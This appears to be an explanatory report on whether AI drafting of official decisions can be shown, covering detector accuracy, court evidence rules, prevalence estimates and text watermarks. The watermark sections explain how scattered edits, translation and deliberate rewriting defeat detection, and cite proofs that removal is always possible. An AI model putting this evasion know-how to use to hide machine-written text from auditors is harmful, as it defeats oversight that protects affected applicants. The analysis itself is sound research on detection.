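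The group's combined result hid large differences among its five readers. One of them caught only 5 of the 30 articles written by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time. A lawyer or judge who finds that a decision "sounds like ChatGPT" may therefore be as reliable as Pangram or no better than chance, and only a test of that reader could show which.

### Templates and standard phrases

None of these tests used refusal letters. The closest evidence is in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, for which Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on 864 documents that US and Chinese official sources published in 2021. The average share of text it flagged was near zero for all ten sources, so official prose does not in itself set off this detector. But these were documents such as regulatory notices, news releases and military essays, and few would have had the fixed phrasing of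 a letter to an applicant. Pangram helped to fund the study, and the paper advises against confident claims about single documents.

Fixed phrasing could make AI text harder to catch. Detectors work because there are usually many ways to express an idea, and a model's choices among them form a pattern. Mathematical proofs leave less room for choice, and Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, found that Pangram 4 caught only about a third of proofs by leading models. They trained their own detector on human and machine proofs, and it caught 92 per cent of the machine proofs while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the human ones. Someone could train a similar detector for refusal letters, but would need many letters written before ChatGPT, and the authorities hold those.

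Templates cause another problem that a more accurate detector would not solve. If a department had a chatbot write its standard paragraphs in 2024, a detector could correctly flag every letter that contains them, including letters from officers who never used AI. Old paragraphs written by people could also hide two AI-written sentences about the applicant. A challenger can avoid both problems by testing only the sentences specific to the case, but may then have too little text for a reliable result.

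### Non-native writers and other languages

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. As *Who Wrote This* (2026) recounts, they gave seven detectors 91 essays written by non-native English speakers for the TOEFL test. The average false positive rate was 61.3 per cent, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent.

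Non-native writers often use common words and simple sentences, so a detector that measures predictability can misclassify their writing as machine-generated. The figures for this error come from an earlier generation of detectors and should not be applied to today's commercial classifiers, but they are a reason to ask for a separate error rate when the official who signed a decision writes in a second language.

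Detectors can perform very poorly in languages other than English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) reports that, in a test on Kazakh, one widely downloaded open detector flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages and tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) found that Originality.ai correctly classified 92 per cent of human articles in Arabic. After two of the models they tested had lightly polished the articles, with an instruction to change about 10 per cent, it classified only 12 per cent of them as human. An error rate measured in English would therefore prove little about a decision in another language.

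### Human drafts that AI has edited

The Arabic result is an extreme case of a general problem. If an official writes a decision and then asks a model to improve it, detectors do not distinguish the result well from a decision that a model drafted.

Saha and colleagues had models correct the grammar, flow and clarity of human peer reviews without changing their content. Pangram labelled 3.1 per cent of the polished reviews as fully "AI", and GPTZero 3.4 per cent. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, report far higher figures for abstracts of published articles whose prose they had asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent.

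Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their designs. Karr and colleagues used a prompt that required changes and did not limit them to grammar. They also counted every score of at least 0.5 as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI" and not "Mixed".

A flag on a draft polished with AI is correct if the challenger claims that someone used AI, but misleading if the claim is that a model wrote the reasons. A detector score therefore could not show that a judge had broken Quebec's guidelines, which allow AI to rephrase but not to draft. Saha and colleagues reached the same conclusion about scientific conferences that allow reviewers to use AI only for polishing.

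The "Mixed" label is less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT and found that false "AI" labels were very rare. Counting "mixed" labels as well, and accepting GPTZero's less confident verdicts, raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

Percentages can also be misread. A result of "98% AI" could be the probability that a model generated the text, the share of the text that resembles AI writing, or a raw score on an arbitrary scale. Pangram's figure for a document is the share of the text that it flagged, not the probability that the official used AI.

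Some newer work tries to identify who supplied a text's ideas as well as who wrote its sentences. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models judged the two separately, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 97 per cent accuracy on ideas in a sample of 860 documents. Judging who supplied the ideas is close to judging whether an official or a model decided a case. But the sample consisted of documents such as news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews, whose authors have a wide choice of what to say. The facts in a refusal come from the case file and its grounds come from the law, and the wording may not show who chose between granting and refusing.

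Deliberately rewriting a model's output to disguise it also weakens detection.

### Asking a chatbot

Some people ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text instead of using a detector. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a 2025 challenge in US federal court to an arbitration award, the petition relied partly on ChatGPT's assessment that AI had generated a passage in the award. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story it had published, and readers mocked the magazine for asking. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

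Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text does not establish whether it did. The model does not retain what it produced for other users or look up a record before it answers. It generates a plausible reply, so either a yes or a no may be wrong.

Detecting whether any AI wrote a text is a separate task, and recent models do it well under controlled conditions. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, gave models a fixed, detailed prompt and 36,427 documents of known origin. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55 per cent accurate on a smaller sample, where guessing would be right about half the time.

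The same study shows why asking a model "Did you write this?" is still a poor test. The best models almost always matched text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to the right company, but Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Like the others, it judged by style. The good results are evidence only about the prompts and models tested, so a litigant who types a casual question into a chat window gets an answer with no known error rate.

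### Detector scores in court

The rulings that have found or suspected AI use in official decisions did not rely on detectors. The judges in Payalef relied on the leftover sentence, and the courts in Quebec and Johannesburg relied on citations to authorities that did not exist. Detector scores have come up more often in disputes over student work.

In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), parents in Massachusetts asked a federal court to undo a school's punishment of their son for using AI in a history project. Turnitin, an essay-checking program used by many schools, had flagged parts of the project. The teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed that the boy had spent about 52 minutes on it, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The judge refused a preliminary injunction. A Munich administrative court took a similar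 approach in 2023, when it upheld a university's rejection of an applicant over a suspected AI essay. The detection software had given only a 45 per cent likelihood of AI, but the examiners had also found the essay strikingly unlike human applicants' work.

In *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a New York court ruled that the university had no valid basis for its misconduct finding against a first-year student whose essay Turnitin had flagged, and ordered it to clear his record.

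These cases apply only partly to official decisions. Courts tend to defer to schools and universities, which helped those that combined a detector score with other evidence. A person challenging an official decision would be using the score against the body that courts defer to, usually without any revision history to support it.

Under *Daubert* (1993) and *Kumho Tire* (1999), a US federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence from a detector considers whether the method is testable and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. Mikros (2025) argues in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that detectors raise concerns under this test because they can wrongly flag non-native writers' work as AI-generated and are easy to evade.

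The newer studies partly answer the first concern by measuring very low error rates for the leading detectors on some kinds of English text, but other weaknesses remain. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so an opposing expert could not simply repeat a result from it. Outsiders also disagree about how GPTZero works, with Epoch AI describing it as a measure of perplexity and burstiness and Saha and colleagues as a trained classifier. Specialists warn against relying on scores alone. *SurfacePrint* (2026), which presents a new detector and had support from a Canadian research network on protecting courts from synthetic content, advises that the detector's results should never be the only evidence in a high-stakes decision. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) likewise concludes that detector results are not forensic proof of misconduct.

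A judge could reasonably admit a detector's score for a long English ruling if an expert explains the score and other evidence supports it. The case for admitting a score for one paragraph of a form letter is much weaker.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which now incorporates the *Daubert* approach, governs expert witnesses. A party might try to avoid that rule by submitting a detector's printout without calling an expert. Under proposed Rule 707, if a machine's output would count as expert opinion coming from a witness, a court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements, including sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

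The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It is not in force and, on the ordinary rule-making timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. Critics object that Rule 702 already covers machine output, and that a separate rule could encourage parties to offer it without an expert.

The rule would make a bare detector score harder to use for someone who suspects that AI drafted a decision. They would have to show that the detector is reliable on documents like the decision, but the tests so far cover abstracts, essays and reviews. The most useful test would be to run the detector on letters the same authority wrote before ChatGPT, which an applicant is unlikely to have.

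## How common AI drafting is in official writing, and what that does to the odds

The chance that AI drafted a flagged letter depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of the authority's letters that are AI-drafted. If no officer used AI, every flag would be false, however good the detector. Several groups of researchers have therefore run detectors over large collections of public documents to estimate how common AI writing is.

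### Ten government sources

Atkinson and O'Bryan used the 2021 official documents on which they had tested Pangram as the baseline for a larger comparison. They collected 3,068 documents from four US government sources and six Chinese government or Communist Party sources, covering 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. For each source, they averaged the fraction of text that Pangram flagged in each document, then averaged the sources for each country.

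The averages rose from near zero in 2021 to 0.05 for the US sources (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese sources (0.02 to 0.12) by 2026. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The table gives the 2026 results for six sources.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Mean fraction flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 0.13 (0.07–0.19) |
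| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 42 | 0.11 (0.02–0.21) |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 (0.04–0.17) |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 0.08 (0.00–0.20) |
| Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices | 86 | No signal |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 5 | No signal |

A mean of 0.07 could come from seven wholly machine-written documents in a hundred, or from a hundred documents that each contain a few AI-written sentences, so it does not show what share of the documents AI wrote. Small samples make the mean even harder to interpret. For example, one entirely flagged press release among thirteen would produce DARPA's mean of 0.08.

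The Federal Register is the closest of these sources to official decisions, because agencies use it to publish rules and notices with legal effect. The detector found no signal there, which is mild evidence that AI was not yet the norm in formal legal drafting in Washington. But the sample included only documents that mention AI or related terms, and the detector could have missed light AI editing. *Military Review* is the furthest from official decisions. It prints essays by officers and defence researchers, so its score does not show how the Army makes decisions.

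There is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. The difference between the two countries is also small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

### Government web pages

A much larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers government websites. It analysed 5.1 million pages captured between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimated that 5.8 per cent of pages on .gov, the domain reserved for US public bodies, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from 2.5 per cent in early 2024. The share of .com pages rose from 7.0 to 29.5 per cent over the same period.

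These are shares of pages, so they do not have the ambiguity of a mean fraction, but they are still an imperfect guide to what officials write now. The archive includes old pages that nobody has changed, so the rate among newly written pages is probably higher. On the other hand, the .gov estimate had risen by only 4.0 percentage points since December 2021, which implies that it was already about 1.8 per cent a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most of that early figure is probably detector error that the researchers' corrections did not remove.

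Neither study includes refusal letters. Authorities send each letter to one person and seldom publish it, so outsiders cannot sample these letters as they can websites.

### Judges and litigants

Courts publish their decisions, but few analyses have measured AI use in them. In March 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI posted an analysis of US federal court opinions from CourtListener, a free online archive. Atkinson and O'Bryan mention it among several informal analyses but don't give a rate of AI use in the opinions.

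More than 60 per cent of the federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). But LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that only 112 of the 502 judges approached replied. If none of the others had ever used AI, the share among all 502 would be about 13 per cent. "Judicial work" also covers far more than drafting, so the survey does not show how often AI drafts opinions.

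Researchers have measured AI drafting much more thoroughly in the documents that litigants file than in official writing. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a civil case, with 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18.0 per cent in early 2026. The true rate may be higher, because the archive contains relatively few complaints by people without lawyers.

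*The New Pro Se* (2026) found a similar rise without a commercial detector. It scored federal complaints on how much their sentence length varied, how often they used words typical of AI prose, and how varied their vocabulary was. After allowing for the rate before AI, the share of flagged complaints rose by 9.8 per cent, or 13.9 per cent among complaints not written on a standard form.

None of this shows how often officials use AI. Litigants without lawyers have strong reasons to use a chatbot, while officials have templates and supervisors, and are sometimes banned from using one. But the rate in the complaints rose from 1 to 18 per cent in three years, so an estimate from 2024 is of little use for a letter from 2026.

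### Why a rate can be sound when a verdict is not

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an immigration department issues 100,000 refusals like Adé's in a year, and someone runs them all through a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI drafts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of letters officers wrote themselves.

| | If AI drafted 5% of letters | If AI drafted 1% of letters |
|---|---|---|
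| AI-drafted letters flagged | 4,500 | 900 |
| Officers' own letters flagged | 475 | 495 |
| All flags | 4,975 | 1,395 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 90% | 65% |

An analyst who knew only the number of flags and the detector's error rates could work out how common AI drafting was:

share AI-drafted = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

With 4,975 flags, this is (4.975% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), or exactly 5 per cent. The analyst only needs to know how many false flags to expect, but an applicant with one flagged letter needs to know whether hers is among the 475 false ones, and she cannot work that out from the formula.

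Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimate false positives from web pages captured before 2022, when the web contained little AI text, and catch rates from texts of known origin. They also let the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of domain, and carry the uncertainty into the final estimate. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used one of the same detectors on almost half a million English pages, but reported the flagged share without correcting it.

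Such a correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and these are hard to establish for legal documents because their vocabulary is narrow and their wording is standard. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI described in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* their study of complaints in four US state courts. They found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of one set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings.

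To recalibrate their detectors, the researchers compared filings from before ChatGPT with filings they could be confident involved AI, because judges had caught invented citations in them. The recalibrated detectors found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints the researchers examined in Santa Clara. Nobody has published a similar calibration for refusal letters.

### One flagged letter and the balance of probabilities

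A flag from the illustrative detector is 180 times as likely on an AI draft as on an officer's own letter (90 ÷ 0.5), so it multiplies the odds of AI drafting by 180. If AI drafted 1 per cent of letters, a flag would raise the odds from 1:99 to 180:99, a probability of about 65 per cent. If AI drafted 5 per cent, a flag would raise the odds from 1:19 to 180:19, or about 90 per cent. If AI drafted less than roughly 0.55 per cent, a flagged letter would more likely be an officer's own than an AI draft.

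Both 65 and 90 per cent exceed the civil standard of "more likely than not", but a court should still hesitate to find AI use on the flag alone, because the calculation depends on the rate of AI drafting in that department at that time. The applicant doesn't know that rate, and the judge has no evidence of it. A ban on generative AI would lower the starting odds if officers obeyed it, and the department could show the court that policy without producing any records about the letter.

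Courts have also been reluctant to decide a case on general odds. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver swerved to avoid a bus she could not identify, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. Massachusetts's highest court held that favourable mathematical chances were not enough. A detector flag is better evidence because it depends on the wording of the letter in dispute. But the starting odds come from other people's letters, and those odds strongly affect the result when AI drafting is rare.

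Evidence from the applicant's own file can make up for low starting odds. If a mistake like the wrong job duties in Adé's letter were three times as likely in an AI draft as in an officer's letter, and did not itself affect the detector, the 65 per cent chance would rise to about 85 per cent. A sworn and credible denial from the officer would lower it. The starting odds also depend on why the letter was tested. An applicant who runs a detector because her letter contains a stranger's job duties starts with better odds than a lawyer who screens thousands of letters and picks out the flagged ones.

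### An authority accused in bulk

If a campaign group published all 1,395 flagged letters from the 1 per cent case as AI-drafted, it would be wrong about 495 of them, more than a third. The department could find officers' own drafts for a few dozen of those letters and use them to discredit the whole list.

The total number of flags would be harder to dismiss. If officers had written all 100,000 letters themselves, the detector should have flagged about 500. An excess of almost 900 is far too large to be chance, so it would be strong evidence that AI drafted some of the letters, though it wouldn't show which ones. The department's best reply would be that the detector wrongly flags human writing more often in official letters than in the texts used to test it. With a false positive rate of 1.4 per cent, letters written by officers could account for every flag.

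The existing baselines do not rule out a troubling false positive rate. Shah and Levy found one flag among 800 older complaints, which is statistically compatible with a rate as high as about 0.7 per cent. At that rate, if AI drafted 1 per cent of letters, only about 56 per cent of flags would be correct. False flags on refusal letters might also come in clusters. If the detector misclassified one standard paragraph, it could wrongly flag every letter containing it, which might be thousands.

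The department could settle much of this by running the detector on several thousand of its letters from before ChatGPT. If it refused, a court might find its complaint about the error rate less persuasive. Even an undisputed excess of flagged letters would not win any individual's case, but it could give applicants a reason to ask for the records behind the letters.

### Choosing where to look

For an auditor or ombudsman with access to the records, false flags matter much less. In the 1 per cent case, 100 letters picked at random would include about one AI draft, while 100 flagged letters would include about 65. Checking the other 35 would take the inspector some time, but nobody would be accused as long as the list stayed private until someone had checked it.

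Atkinson and O'Bryan propose a similar use for their measurements. An outside group could test the same sources every month, with selection rules fixed in advance, and use a rising score to decide where to conduct interviews or search purchasing records. The group could also compare its results with the inventories of AI uses that US agencies must publish, which auditors have found incomplete. The Defense Department, which includes *Military Review* and DARPA, is exempt from that requirement, so its published text may be one of the few signs of AI use there that outsiders can see.

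If an agency's inventory did not match its prose, that would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove concealment, since an individual author may have used a chatbot privately. Low scores are even weaker evidence. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that public monitoring could encourage countermeasures, and an agency that rewrote its AI drafts to avoid detection would look much like one that had stopped using AI.

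## Watermarks in generated text

Detectors judge a letter by its style, and nobody has published how often they wrongly flag refusal letters. A watermark reduces that uncertainty. It is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into its model's word choices, and someone with the right key can test for it later. Because the provider designed the pattern, a tester can calculate how often human writing would match it by chance.

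Providers have only recently begun to watermark text at scale. Google started with its Gemini app in 2024, Anthropic followed with new Claude models in August 2026, and OpenAI announced its own watermark for ChatGPT in October 2026. Watermarks are therefore unlikely to help with most of the AI-drafted decisions that courts have examined so far.

### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark works just before the model picks a token:

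1. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same previous token always give the same split.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token using the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again with a new split.

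Suppose a model is equally likely to call an applicant's savings "insufficient" or "inadequate". If only "inadequate" is green and δ is 2, "inadequate" becomes about 7.4 times as likely as "insufficient". Both words suit the sentence, so the reader doesn't notice the change.

An earlier, "hard" version of the scheme forbids red tokens altogether. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that this can damage the text where few tokens would fit. After "Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship", the model could not write "Canada" if that token happened to be red. Under the soft version, a model that gave "Canada" a 99 per cent probability would still write it at least 93 per cent of the time, but that position in the text would give the tester almost no evidence.

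The tester needs the key but not the model. They recreate the split at each token, count the green ones and calculate:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around γT, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

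If half the vocabulary is green, 400 unmarked tokens should include about 200 green ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 240 gives z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach. If an official then rewrites half of the text, the 200 remaining tokens still include about 120 green ones, but the 200 new tokens include only about 100. The total of 220 gives z = 2, which about 2 in 100 unmarked texts would reach.

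### Testing a refusal letter

In this example, where 60 per cent of the marked tokens are green, z equals 0.2 × √T, so a tester needs 400 marked tokens, or roughly 300 words, to reach z = 4. Many refusal letters are that long, but a model may have written only a small part of the letter.

Suppose a model wrote 60 tokens of a 400-token letter, about the applicant's evidence, and the other 340 came from an old template. If 36 of the model's tokens were green, the whole letter would contain about 206 green tokens and score z = 0.6, which more than a quarter of unmarked letters would reach. Scoring only the model's 60 tokens would raise z to about 1.5, but about 6 per cent of unmarked passages would reach that, so neither result would persuade a court.

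Templates can mislead this test, as they can a detector. The formula treats each unmarked token as an independent coin toss, but under a fixed key a standard phrase has almost the same pattern of red and green tokens every time. A standard paragraph on appeal rights that happened to contain many green tokens would raise the score of every letter that included it, so the tester should remove such paragraphs before running the test.

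Quotations need the same treatment. An officer who copies two paragraphs from an applicant's study plan will also copy the watermark if the applicant wrote the plan with a model that watermarks its output.

### How SynthID-Text differs

The green-list scheme raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the key and the few preceding tokens determine whether a candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, a random draw settles ties, and the overall winner goes into the text. When the model is almost certain of the next word, nearly all the candidates are that word, so the tournament can rarely pick a different one.

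To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the numbers for each token and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the watermark has a distorting mode, which slightly reduces quality to make the watermark stronger, and a non-distorting mode, which preserves quality. In the non-distorting mode, each word keeps its original probability when averaged over possible keys, although any particular key determines each choice.

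Google tested the non-distorting mode by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users, across about 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is strong evidence that a provider can mark text without annoying its customers, but the ratings do not measure whether a tester could find the mark in a letter that an official had edited. Dathathri and colleagues measured detection separately, on publicly available models, and found that SynthID-Text outperformed earlier methods.

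Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI says its own method, textGrain, did at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it published no figures for that comparison.

### Short, formulaic and edited text

OpenAI has published some detection rates for textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. It did substantially worse on mathematical text, which leaves less freedom in wording. An official letter probably falls between psychology and mathematics, since its legal phrases are fixed but an officer can describe an applicant's evidence in many ways.

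Detection fell to 17 per cent when a quarter of the words had changed. In schemes like SynthID-Text, the pattern at each position depends on the tokens just before it, so replacing one token also disrupts the positions that follow. If a scheme uses the four preceding tokens and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24 per cent of positions (0.75 to the fifth power) keep both their own token and the four before it. OpenAI's method may work differently, but in a scheme like this, scattered edits can remove most of the evidence. An official who rewrites one whole paragraph and leaves the next alone does much less damage to the watermark than one who spreads changes throughout the text.

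If a person translates a marked English draft into French, the watermark disappears because it depends on the choice of English words. But when Claude translates a decision that an officer wrote personally, the translation carries Claude's mark because Claude chose every word.

Light editing by a model is harder to classify. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that people who use Claude only to clean up their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. Anthropic replies that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may make too few changes for a test to detect. Both can be right, because the amount of editing varies. A judge who followed Quebec's guidelines by having a model rephrase reasons they had already written might produce a clearly watermarked ruling, while one who asked only for spelling corrections probably would not.

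### Proofs that a watermark can be removed

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every deliberate attempt to remove it. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still as good as the original, and has a way of making small changes that often preserve its quality. The attacker repeats such changes, discarding the bad ones, until the text no longer has any useful connection to the original. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

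Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved a more general limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Their measure of a detector is the probability that it ranks a random AI text above a random human one, known as AUROC. For any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of AI and human texts differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector, given one AI text and one human text, would correctly tell which was which only 68 per cent of the time. A watermark works by raising TV, and rewriting the text lowers it again. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that small differences add up over longer texts, so detection remains possible with enough words unless the two distributions are identical.

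These proofs matter less for a hurried officer who pastes in a draft than for one with something to hide, because the hurried officer will usually leave some of the watermark in place. But if a department bans AI drafting, a negative test is poor evidence that an officer obeyed, since an officer who broke the ban would have a reason to remove the watermark.

### The EU's marking duty

Whether a letter could contain a watermark increasingly depends on the law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Puccetti (2026) concluded in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission,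 that no single method meets all the requirements.

The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing. Puccetti notes that the Act does not define assistance. Correcting an officer's spelling would presumably be exempt, and drafting reasons from notes would not, but many uses fall between the two.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, introduced this extension. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

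The Act defines a provider broadly enough to include a public authority that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry in the EU that built its own tool for drafting refusals might therefore have to mark the text, and might then also hold the key. A ministry that only buys ChatGPT accounts has no duty under Article 50(2). Article 50(4) separately covers some organisations that publish AI-generated text.

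A code of practice, final since June 2026, describes how providers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission, but the duties in the Act are binding. According to the news industry's standards body, IPTC (2026), providers following the code are to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and logging is optional. Plain text pasted into a letter has no place for signed metadata, so only the watermark can remain.

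Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the code requires a watermark in free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. PPC Land adds that, according to the code, watermarks may be less reliable in text. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, so an officer who asks a chatbot for one paragraph about an applicant's finances may receive text that the provider did not have to watermark.

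### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, rely more on visible notices. Services that generate text must label it, for example at the beginning or end, and must put a hidden label in the metadata of the files they produce. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. An official who copied only the middle of an answer would copy neither label.

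The rules also let a user request text without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then log who received the text and keep that log for at least six months. The log could be more useful than the label to someone who later challenges a decision.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to build hidden disclosures into AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects them. The Act does not cover text, so it would not help someone in California check whether AI wrote a letter refusing them a benefit.

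### Letters that carry no mark

The EU's duty has had uneven effects outside the EU. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that supported models mark their text worldwide, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default, OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU. Organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can turn on marking in any country, but only for some models.

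Adé's refusal letter dates from February 2026, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI watermarked text. Even a letter written today might have no watermark if a Canadian department used ChatGPT. The British Home Office's tool for searching country policy also runs on an OpenAI model, and whether its new text is watermarked could depend on a setting that the Home Office controls.

The date of a text matters even when the model is known. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had no text watermark in September 2026 but had one by 8 November. A negative test on a letter from October would therefore reveal little about whether the officer had used that model. Anthropic also warns that some older models may not mark text reliably when a customer changes settings such as temperature.

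Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a larger gap. Whoever runs one controls how it picks each word and can leave the watermark out. Puccetti adds that users can also retrain these models, which makes it harder to build a mark into the model itself. A department might run an open-weight model for good reasons, such as keeping asylum files off a company's servers, and would produce unmarked text without trying to hide anything.

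### Who can have a letter tested

Keeping the key secret protects a watermark, because someone with the key could forge the mark or check whether they had removed it. A detector open to everyone would create some of the same risks, so providers decide who may use theirs.

| Provider | Text it marks | Who can test plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, police, media, independent researchers and EU civil society groups |
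| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere, output from customers' own software if they opt in | Researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case |
| Google | Gemini text | No public test |

The Google entry is based on a guide by the editing service Vappingo, which says that Google's public check accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text. OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

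Anthropic's examples of eligible users do not include courts, defence lawyers or people affected by a decision, although the list is not exhaustive. The code of practice does little to help these groups. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code normally requires signatories to provide a free detection tool but restricts watermark tests on free-form text to specialists.

An applicant would therefore need help from a journalist, researcher or campaign group with access. A court could appoint an expert to apply for it, or ask the provider to run the test. If the provider refused, a judge in Canada or Britain might need an American court's help to compel an American company. The applicant would also have to repeat the process with each provider, because Anthropic's detector cannot recognise OpenAI's mark. Puccetti suggests a central verifier, a trusted body that would send a submitted text to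 every participating provider's detector.

The code does provide for useful evidence. PLMJ says that a tester can export the result with a digital signature, a timestamp and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. If anyone changed a word, the hash would no longer match, so a judge could confirm that the expert had tested the letter in the court file. The opposing party would still need access to the detector to repeat the test, and a US judge applying *Daubert* would want to know whether the method's error rate holds for official letters.

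Confidentiality is another obstacle, since testing an asylum refusal means sending it to the company that holds the key. *VOW* (2026) proposes detection that is "oblivious" and "verifiable". In cryptography, these terms mean that the key holder does not learn what text it is checking and that the person asking can confirm the key holder answered honestly. Such a system could suit courts, but *VOW* tested it on generated news-like passages of about 209 tokens, not on official decisions.

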